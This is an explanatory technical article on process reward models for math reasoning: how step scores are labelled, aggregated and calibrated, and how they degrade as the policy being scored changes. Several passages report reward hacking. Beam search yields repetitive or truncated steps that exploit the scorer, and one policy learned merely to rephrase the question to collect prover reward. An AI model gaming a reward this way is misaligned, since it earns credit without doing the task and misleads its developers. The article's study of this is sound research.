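# How process reward models generalise to the reasoning steps of improving policies

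## What does a process reward model score, and why does a changing policy matter?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's solution to a problem. Researchers developed PRMs mainly for mathematics, where language models do better if they write out their working before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Any step of the working can be wrong, and the scores are meant to show which. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search for better ones, and to train the model that writes them.

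The model that writes the reasoning is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding what they do. In an early DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) define the policy as a map from the problem statement and the steps so far to a next step. The problem and the steps so far make up the prefix. A step is a piece of the solution that gets its own score, usually a line or a paragraph, and its boundaries depend more on formatting than on logic. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained their policy to put each step on a new line. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) split solutions at blank lines.

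The simpler alternative is an outcome reward, a single reward for the whole solution. When a rule can check the final answer, the reward is called verifiable and takes almost no effort to compute. For example, the answers in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, are all integers, so a program can check them by comparing two strings. When no answer key is available, developers can train an outcome reward model to predict from the text whether the answer is right.

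Outcome rewards don't distinguish sound reasoning from bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues compared a policy trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human solutions. The two gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%), but among solutions with right answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% from the answer-trained policy and 11.4% from the imitation-trained one. The raters disagreed a lot, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Lightman and colleagues also argue that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one failed adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is.

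### From four scores to one

Take a made-up problem. Pens cost £3 each, and a shop takes 10% off any order above £20. What do eight pens cost? A policy writes four steps, and a PRM scores them (the scores are invented too):

1. Eight pens at £3 each come to £24. Score: 0.95.
2. £24 is more than £20, so the discount applies. Score: 0.90.
3. Ten per cent of £24 is £4.80. Score: 0.20.
4. £24 minus £4.80 is £19.20, which is the answer. Score: 0.85.

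The right answer is £21.60. An outcome reward would be zero and wouldn't show why, whereas the step scores point to step 3. To compare this solution with others, a developer has to combine the four scores into one. The minimum is 0.20. The product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.85, or about 0.145. The mean is 0.725, which would make the solution look decent.

The choice can change which solution ranks highest. Suppose the policy also wrote two sound solutions, one with four steps scored 0.70 each and one with nine steps scored 0.80 each.

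| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount, four steps | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.725 | 0.85 |
| Sound, four steps | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sound, nine steps | 0.80 | 0.134 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mean ranks the wrong solution above the terse sound one because three good steps make up for a bad one. The product ranks the wrong solution above the nine-step one because each extra step multiplies the score by another number below 1. In this example, only the minimum ranks both sound solutions above the wrong one.

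In practice, choosing the product or the minimum can make little difference. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the step scores. They note that this slightly penalises long solutions. The product solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, against 77.6% with the minimum. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the minimum in *Math-Shepherd*. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping only the last step's score worked best for PRMs that learned to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, although this rule looks perverse in the pen example. The last prediction already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the predictions would count the same chance of success several times.

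The subtraction in step 4 of the pen solution is right, given the wrong number before it, but whether the step counts as correct depends on the labelling convention. Uesato and colleagues would label it incorrect, because their labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first mistake, so its scores beyond that point are extrapolation. Conventions also differ over steps that are true but unjustified. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives labels from the formal proof checker Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this mismatch may explain most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

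### Training and labels

Training a PRM is ordinary supervised learning. Each step t in the training set carries a label yₜ, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM outputs a score rₜ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

With labels 1, 1, 0 on the first three steps of the pen solution, the loss is 0.38. If the PRM had given the faulty step 0.90 instead of 0.20, the loss would be 2.46, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a standard loss for discriminative PRMs, which output a score directly. A generative PRM first writes an analysis of the step and then a verdict. The sum in the formula above covers only the steps in the training set, so it does not directly constrain the score of a step unlike any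 of them.

Labels can come from people. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by having labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. One fixed model, a fine-tuned GPT-4, wrote all the solutions.

Wang and colleagues replaced the labellers with a completer, a language model that finishes the solution from a given prefix several times (eight in their case). A step's hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the known right answer, and its soft label is the fraction of completions that do. These Monte Carlo labels need no human labour, but they record whether or how often the completer reaches the right answer from that step, rather than whether the step is correct.

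Developers can also ask a language model to judge each step, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies this method to systems that look up documents before answering. The judging model agreed with the research team's hand labels on 50 trajectories 84% of the time. Agreement with a frontier model's labels was close on final answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance) but barely above chance on intermediate reasoning steps (0.12).

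### Three uses, with rising pressure

The mildest use of a PRM is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N complete solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and their PRM's lead over majority voting (taking the most common final answer) widened as N grew. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so every candidate is a solution the policy would have written anyway, if only rarely.

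Guided search uses the PRM's scores while solutions are still being written. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) describes a beam search in which the policy proposes N first steps, the search keeps the best-scoring fraction, and the policy writes several continuations of each, for up to 40 rounds. The search therefore selects at every step, whereas best-of-N selects once, among finished solutions. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as the search budget grew, while best-of-N with the same PRM did not. Some of the solutions that beam search produced ended in repetitive steps, and others stopped after one or two steps. On moderately hard problems, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, so optimising harder against the PRM can help when the policy seldom finds the right answer unaided.

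Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Wang and colleagues give a reward at the end of every step using PPO, a standard algorithm, and each update makes high-scoring steps more likely in the next batch. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a policy moves from its starting point when optimised against reward models that score whole responses for human preference. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting, it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

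Gao and colleagues warn against using this distance to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and a brief training run may well put less optimisation pressure on a scorer than picking the best of 60,000 samples. But reinforcement learning leaves the most room for reward hacking, where a policy gains reward without doing the task, because it changes what the policy writes, while best-of-N can only pick from what an unchanged policy writes.

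### A fixed scorer and a moving policy

A PRM learns from one collection of steps, but training then changes the policy whose steps it must score. *Math-Shepherd* reports an early sign that this can make the PRM less useful. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions from the model Mistral-7B gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, against 35.1% for majority voting. After reinforcement learning with step rewards, the PRM's choices were 41.1% accurate, below majority voting at 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the initial PRM was not good enough for the stronger policy.

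That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reversal amounts to about six problems, and on GSM8K the PRM's lead only shrank, from 3.2 points to 1.0. Majority voting also gains when the policy improves, so the PRM need not have become worse. In preliminary experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that retraining the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning made no significant difference. But their problems were easy and their training ran for only five rounds, so the policy may not have changed much.

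"Policy shift" usually means a difference between the policy whose steps trained the PRM and the policy whose steps it now scores. The term covers three changes that are worth distinguishing.

A policy's style of reasoning can change while its correctness stays the same. A new policy may write longer steps, skip routine algebra, check its own results or abandon an attempt and start again, and the PRM may have been trained on few or no labels for such steps. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even by best-of-N, when the solutions came from Google's PaLM 2 instead of GPT-4. The paper attributes this, as a hypothesis, to the difference between the two models' outputs.

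Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, paired two PRMs with two policies on 50 MATH problems. They ran each PRM repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and its scores varied more on solutions from a policy unlike the ones that generated its training data. In one case, a PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, but the wrong step's score varied much more between runs. Because policies differ in their mistakes as well as their style, neither study isolates the effect of style.

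A policy's errors can also change while its style stays the same. A policy that has stopped making arithmetic slips will still make other errors, which the old training set seldom covers. Lightman and colleagues give an example from a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls. The solution counts five ways to swap a matching colour, one per colour, but overlooks that the second person then holds two balls of that colour and could return either. The sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one, and their PRM missed the mistake. Such flaws may become more common as policies take on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions that reached the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problems.

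Selecting solutions by score can favour wrong ones even when the policy's style and kinds of error stay the same. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 100 tries, and a PRM gives high scores to 90% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 9 right solutions and about 20 wrong ones get high scores, so about two thirds of the high-scoring solutions are wrong. Gao and colleagues give a general version. If the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings an expected Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of quality. With equal variances, that is half a point.

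Lightman and colleagues used this effect to choose which solutions to label. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

Reinforcement learning can cause all three changes at once, so a fall in a PRM's accuracy during training is not enough to identify the cause. Developers can separate some of the causes. If a PRM gives low scores to solutions that human checkers have found sound, the new style is the likely cause, since there are no errors to miss. The effect of selection is harder to remove. With a frozen policy, a developer can score random samples instead of the top-ranked ones. Once a policy has trained on the scores, selection affects even its random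 samples, because past scores have shaped what it tends to write.

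## Can one step score be right for two different policies?

A policy shift can make a PRM's score wrong even for a step that appeared in its training data, depending on what the PRM learned to predict. Step correctness is a property of the text; for example, ten per cent of £24 is £2.40 whichever policy writes it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a correctness label shouldn't vary with the policy. Success probability is the chance that a particular policy, continuing from the prefix, reaches the right final answer, so it varies with the policy by definition. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name "PRM" for models that judge the current step, and use "value model" for those that predict future success. Most of the field calls both PRMs, but a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is closer to a value model.

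A single step score can be right for every policy if it measures whether the step is correct. If it measures how often a policy succeeds from that step, it can be right for two policies only where they succeed equally often, because the PRM's input includes the problem and the steps but doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution.

The two targets can also rank steps differently. Suppose a problem can be soundly started either by listing the cases one by one or by making a substitution that needs careful handling. An early policy reaches the right answer 40% of the time after listing and 10% after substituting. After training, the figures are 50% and 90%. Both steps get the maximum correctness score before and after training, so that score doesn't help in choosing between them. A success score learned from the early policy ranks listing higher, even after training has made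 substituting the better choice.

### What better fitting leaves behind

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a success score into two parts. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability of the policy whose continuations supplied the training labels, and q₂ that of the policy now using the PRM. Then

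r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

This is an identity because it subtracts q₁ and adds it back. The first term is how far the PRM is from its training target, and more data or better training can shrink it. The second term doesn't contain r, so even a PRM that has learned its target perfectly (r = q₁) has an error of q₁ − q₂ for the new policy.

Fitting the old policy more closely can increase a PRM's error on the new one. Suppose q₁ is 0.50 for the old policy and q₂ is 0.65 for the new one, which has improved. A PRM score of 0.60 is 0.10 too high for the old policy and 0.05 too low for the new one. If further training lowers the score to 0.50, it becomes correct for the old policy but 0.15 too low for the new one.

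Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error on problems that combine images and text. They built a PRM on InternVL3-8B, an open model that reads images, and left the geometry dataset Geometry3K out of its training data. The PRM's errors were scattered around zero on fresh examples from a dataset it had trained on, but were much larger on Geometry3K. The labels came from the same policy in both cases, so these errors belong to the first term. To test for the second term, they had a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, continue each prefix 16 times. The PRM's scores were too high on average for this model on a familiar dataset (UniGeo), and by a wider margin on an unfamiliar one (MathVision).

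But comparing r with the weaker model's success rate measures r − q₂, the sum of both terms. On UniGeo the PRM probably predicts q₁ fairly well, so most of the bias there plausibly comes from the change of model. On MathVision the problems are new too, and the weaker model also wrote the prefixes, so the extra bias could come from either term. Running the original completer from the same prefixes would have estimated q₁ and separated the two terms.

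Their method replaces the PRM's single score with a weighted average of scores from several heads. A small network gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be reliable on the current prefix. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's score and β controls the strength of the adjustment, so lower scores count for more. If the network weights two heads equally and they score a step 0.9 and 0.5, this adjustment with β = 0.2 lowers the combined score from 0.70 to about 0.55. Across four benchmarks, the full method reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%.

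However, the second adjustment uses no information about the new policy and can only lower the score. This suits a PRM whose labels came from a stronger model than the one it now scores, but a policy that improves during reinforcement learning may become stronger than the completer that produced the labels. The policy's success probabilities would then tend to be higher than the labels imply, so lowering the scores would add to the error.

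### Calibration across policies

A success score is calibrated if, among steps scored around 0.7, about 70% of continuations succeed. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested calibration for six policies, mainly with Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM. They had each policy continue its own prefixes many times and compared the success rates with the PRM's scores. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped steps with similar scores, took the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps.

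On 500 MATH problems, the PRM's error was 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest policy, and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest. Most of the error was overestimation. This pattern is expected if the PRM learned what stronger models can do.

On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, the weakest policy did not get the most inflated scores. The largest error, 0.51, was for a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, even though it was the most accurate of the six policies at 14% per attempt. The error was only 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 0.4%. Perhaps the weakest policy's steps look bad enough for the PRM to give them suitably low scores, while more fluent reasoning that also ends in failure gets high ones, but the study doesn't test this.

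Some of the overestimation also arises because Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM to find faulty steps, with labels of 0 or 1, rather than to predict the policy's success. If a step is valid but the policy succeeds from it only 30% of the time, a score near 1 correctly marks the step as valid but overestimates the chance of success. Park and colleagues' measurements show that developers shouldn't read such scores as success probabilities, but they don't show that the PRM misjudged the steps.

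To recalibrate the PRM for a given policy, Park and colleagues took 500 MATH training questions, had the policy continue its own partial solutions, and retrained the PRM's output layer on the success rates of those continuations. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th percentile and the median, so a cautious developer can use a low estimate. For the R1-style Qwen model on AIME, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Because this approach estimates q₂ directly, it can reduce both terms of the decomposition, but only for the policy that supplied the continuations. A policy in training would need new continuations as it changed.

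Calibration matters most when a developer uses the score's actual value, for example to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts to get at least one right answer with probability C. For a 99% chance, that is 2 attempts at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. Park and colleagues used this rule to set the number of samples for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, up to 64 per problem. With the original scores, the model got about one sample per problem and its accuracy was 23%, compared with 48% when it used all 64. With recalibrated scores, its accuracy was 46%, using 64% of the maximum number of samples.

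Best-of-N and beam search only require a PRM to rank candidates correctly. Park and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true probabilities preserves their order, so a PRM that is uniformly too optimistic can still rank perfectly. But the correct order can differ between policies, as it does for listing and substituting, and rescaling all the old scores in the same way cannot fix that.

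There is a special case in which one number does suit two policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, define the reward for a step as

r = (1/η) ln E₀[exp(ηR)]

Here R is 1 if a completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, E₀ is the average over completions by the initial policy, and η is a positive constant. When η is close to 0, r is close to the fraction of completions that succeed, which is the soft Monte Carlo label. As η grows, r approaches 1 for any step with some chance of success, much like the hard label.

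Now suppose reinforcement learning maximises R with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, weighted by 1/η. The policy that is optimal for this objective gives the same r from its own completions, through a different formula:

r = −(1/η) ln E*[exp(−ηR)]

With η = 2 and an initial policy that succeeds half the time, the optimal policy succeeds 88% of the time, and both formulas give a score of 0.72. The first formula gets there by adjusting the initial policy's success rate upward, and the second by adjusting the optimal policy's downward. They agree only when the second uses completions from the exact optimal policy, so anyone who takes completions from a policy partway through training has to move gradually from the first formula to the second.

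The paper reports best-of-N gains of about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH over existing PRMs. These gains presumably come from how well a PRM learns the rescaled labels rather than from the new target itself. When R is 0 or 1, r always rises with the initial policy's success rate, and the paper ranks solutions by their lowest-scoring step. A PRM that had learned the new labels perfectly would therefore pick the same solutions as one that had learned ordinary soft labels perfectly.

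### Faults in Monte Carlo labels

Developers also use Monte Carlo labels as an inexpensive substitute for judgements of correctness, and here the completer's ability causes further errors. In an invented example, one prefix ends in an arithmetic slip and another ends in a valid step that leaves a difficult calculation to finish. A weak completer and a strong one each continue both prefixes eight times, and a step counts as good if any attempt reaches the correct answer.

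| Last step of the prefix | Weak completer | Strong completer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 0 of 8, bad | 7 of 8, good | Bad |
| Valid but difficult step | 0 of 8, bad | 6 of 8, good | Good |

The weak completer mislabels the valid step because it can't finish the calculation. The strong completer mislabels the slip because it corrects the mistake. All four counts may accurately estimate the probability of success, but they don't measure whether a step is correct. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since any threshold that rejects the slip at 7 of 8 also rejects the valid step at 6 of 8. Comparing the two completers' labels doesn't help either, because each completer gives both steps the same label.

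Giving the completer more tries doesn't solve the problem either. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. When p rises from 5% to 25%, the chance that the step is labelled good rises from 34% to 90%, though the step hasn't changed. With enough tries, every step from which the completer can recover is labelled good.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared sources of labels by training a PRM on each. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with Monte Carlo estimates from completions and once with a judge model. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was better at finding errors, averaging 46.5 on ProcessBench against 40.1, though the one trained on Monte Carlo labels did better on the easiest problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K's 264,000 human-labelled examples scored higher still, at 56.5, but its solutions were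 different too, whereas only the labels differ in the first comparison.

The order reversed for best-of-8. Monte Carlo labels gave 65.9% accuracy, the judge's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and majority voting beat all three at 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because best-of-N counts correct final answers, which Monte Carlo labels help a PRM to predict, whereas ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first mistake.

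Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of successes a step needed to count as good. Performance on both tests fell as they raised this threshold, so requiring a single success worked best. A higher threshold accepts fewer wrong steps but rejects more valid ones, and in their data the second effect seems to have outweighed the first.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. On the larger set of 3 million examples, hard and soft labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think soft labels do worse because they give many correct steps values below 1.

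However, filtering by agreement makes labels cleaner by discarding disputed cases. In the invented example, a sound judge would disagree with the strong completer about the slip and with the weak completer about the valid step, so the filter would drop the step each completer got wrong. The PRM's training data may then contain few difficult valid steps or repairable slips, and an improving policy may write more of both.

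### Removing success that came from self-correction

Xie and colleagues try to correct the labels instead. They distinguish false positives, where the completer fixes a wrong step later on, from false negatives, where it fails after a correct one. To find false positives, a language model checks whether each continuation that reaches the right answer explicitly revises or contradicts the step. If it does, they count the continuation as a failure for that step. They then apply the usual rule to the revised counts.

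In the invented example, suppose that all seven successful continuations openly correct the slip. Removing these lowers the strong completer's count for the slip from 7 of 8 to 0 of 8, so the slip is correctly labelled bad, while the valid step keeps its 6 successes. The weak completer has no successes to remove, so the valid step is still labelled bad.

To test the method, Xie and colleagues compared labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as completer, uncorrected labels agreed with the human ones 61.0% of the time. Correction raised agreement to 68.2% with a 7B judge and 71.0% with a 14B judge, the best result for any completer.

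Larger completers didn't help much. Before correction, agreement was 61.0% for the 7B and 14B general models and 63.1% for the 32B one, while a 1.5B model specialised for mathematics reached 65.5%. After correction, the 32B model's labels were less accurate than the 7B model's, possibly because a strong completer can fix a mistake without saying so, by continuing with the right number, and the judge looks only for explicit revisions.

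To fix false negatives, Xie and colleagues train the PRM on the corrected labels and then use it to score the training steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score. They then train again, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds. The two corrections together raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4, and about half of the gain came from removing self-corrected successes.

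In one of their examples, a PRM trained on raw Monte Carlo labels scored a correct conversion from base 3 at only 40 out of 100, while the final PRM scored it at 89. In another, the score for a step that relied on 481 being prime (it is 13 × 37) fell from 89 with the first PRM to 36 with the final one.

Relabelling from the PRM's own scores assumes that a strong disagreement between score and label usually means the label is wrong. That is reasonable for scattered errors, which a PRM has trouble fitting, but less so for systematic ones. If the completer fails after nearly every use of a difficult technique, the PRM can learn that the technique is bad, and its scores will then match the wrong labels.

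### Scoring progress with a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, question whether correctness is what developers should reward in the first place. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to finding an answer, and they judge a step reward by how much it helps the policy find right answers. On their account, the reward should measure progress, the change in success probability that a step brings about:

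progress = q(after the step) − q(before the step)

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of the step. It separates the step's contribution from the chance of success the prefix already had. In an example in the paper, a beam search has to choose among continuations of two prefixes. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from the better prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from the worse one. A search that ranks by success probability keeps the first step and drops the worse prefix altogether. If progress is added to the score, the search may keep the second step.

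Progress also needs a policy to measure it under, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. They add it to the policy's own success probability, so the effective reward for a step is

qπ(after the step) + α × progress under the prover

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the progress term. In reinforcement learning, the outcome reward already supplies the first term on average.

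If the prover is the policy itself, the second term adds nothing new. Its q(before the step) is the same for every step the policy could take at that point, so subtracting it doesn't change which steps the reward favours. This leaves the outcome signal multiplied by 1 + α, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

A different prover can be too weak or too strong. If it fails from almost every prefix, or succeeds from almost every prefix, its success probability hardly changes between steps. If the strong completer in the earlier example also succeeded in 7 of 8 tries before the arithmetic slip, the slip would count as zero progress. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a strong prover's success probability without subtracting the earlier value was worse. It produced policies that only rephrased the question, since the prover could still solve the problem after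 that.

They build useful provers by letting the policy make K attempts and keeping the best. If the policy succeeds with probability q and the selection is perfect, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The any-of-eight rule for Monte Carlo labels follows the same formula with K = 8. For two alternative steps from which the policy succeeds 10% and 30% of the time, the figures are:

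| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Best of 4 doubles the contrast between the steps, but best of 32 almost removes it. Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy, in an idealised setting with exact success probabilities. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's progress values across the steps the policy might take, and falls when the prover and the policy strongly disagree about which steps are good. It does not require the prover to solve problems better than the policy.

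The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search guided by verifiers trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. This comparison changes the search method as well as the score, but progress also beat success probability when both guided a beam search. Best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27B policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

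In reinforcement learning with the 2B and 9B policies, adding progress rewards improved test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained only 1–2% over outcome rewards. The best prover for both policies was the 2B model from before reinforcement learning.

Within a few updates the policies were stronger than that prover, yet the fixed verifier still helped. A progress score describes the prover and isn't meant to equal the current policy's success probability, so the gap between the two policies no longer counts as an error in the score. But the verifier can still mispredict the prover's progress on steps unlike its training data, which is the first term of the decomposition. The steps that help the prover most can also become poor choices for the current policy.

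In the example of listing and substituting, if the early policy is the prover and has a 30% chance of success before either step, listing makes progress of 0.10 and substituting of −0.20. The improved policy succeeds 50% of the time after listing and 90% after substituting. With α = 1, the effective rewards are 0.60 and 0.70, so substituting still gets the higher reward. With α = 3, they are 0.80 and 0.30, so the reward favours listing, which is the worse choice for the improved policy. The outcome term changes as the policy learns, but the progress term is still based on the original prover, so the weight that helps early in training may be too large later. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would increase the gains, but they couldn't run that experiment, and they leave open how to choose good provers for a policy that keeps changing.

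## Do step scores carry over to other models' solutions and other kinds of error?

A PRM learns from the steps of one or a few models on a limited range of problems, so it may miss kinds of mistakes that were rare in its training data. A PRM that had fully learned to recognise correct steps could score any model's work.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding on 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections with olympiad-level questions, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because models break up their work differently, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to divide every solution again into steps of similar size.

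Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the first wrong step in each solution, or the whole solution as sound. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. A solution stayed in the test only if three experts gave the same verdict, and about 30% were dropped.

In one case, Qwen2-7B-Instruct has to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads toward 28° instead of the correct 152°. A PRM gets credit for this case only if the first step it scores below a threshold, often 0.5, is the one containing that claim. For a solution with no errors, it must score every step above the threshold.

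If a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on sound ones, the reported score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 drops sharply if a PRM either misses most first errors or rejects most sound solutions. A PRM that finds 4% of first errors and passes 95% of sound solutions gets an F1 of 7.7, although the ordinary mean of the two rates is about 50.

### Results on easy and hard problems

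*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists ProcessBench results for 22 models. The two 7B PRMs below were both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one on the Monte Carlo labels of *Math-Shepherd* and the other on the human labels of PRM800K. The 72B PRM comes from Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model prompted to find the first error.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
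|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| 7B PRM, PRM800K labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels finds almost no errors on hard problems. Its accuracy on flawed solutions falls from 46.4% on GSM8K to 4.0% on Omni-MATH, while its accuracy on error-free ones stays near 95%. Because it passes nearly every solution to hard problems, using it as a reward there would give a policy very little training signal.

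Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM, also becomes much too strict on Omni-MATH. It passes only 42% of sound solutions there, compared with 83% on GSM8K, and finds 14% of the errors. Zheng and colleagues set its threshold at the value that worked best on GSM8K, which may partly explain the drop. A policy trained on such scores would lose reward for good reasoning.

The PRM800K result is more encouraging, because it shows that a PRM trained on one model's steps can find many of the mistakes that other models make. A version of GPT-4 wrote all of PRM800K's solutions, while Qwen and Llama models wrote all of ProcessBench's. The PRM still scored 62.6 on MATH after Zheng and colleagues removed training examples that used ProcessBench problems. It also scored 68.2 on GSM8K, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems. The gap between the two 7B PRMs can't be attributed to labels alone, since their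 training solutions also differ, but Monte Carlo labels do mark wrong steps as correct when the completer can repair them.

Newer PRMs haven't always done better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares a new training method with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025. The new model was 4.2% better on the MATH subset, but the older one had the best overall score. The paper attributes that score to the large amount of step-level supervision used to train the older model.

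### Difficulty and policy shift together

Policy shift may not fully explain the fall in PRM performance from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, because the harder subsets differ in several ways. Their problems are further from the ones the PRMs trained on. The mix of models that wrote the solutions also changes, because Zheng and colleagues dropped four of the less accurate models from the two hardest subsets. Those four had written 96 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions.

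The labels are also less reliable on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. For flawed solutions, the first three experts agreed 67% of the time on GSM8K and 48% on Omni-MATH. Some of a PRM's apparent mistakes on Omni-MATH may therefore be mistakes in the labels, even though many solutions were discarded because the experts disagreed about them.

Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm, but the difference in length is too small to explain the results. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. The PRM with PRM800K labels passes 95.3% of sound GSM8K solutions, which corresponds to about 99.1% of steps if its false alarms are independent. At that rate per step, it would pass about 93% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, but it passes only 86.1%.

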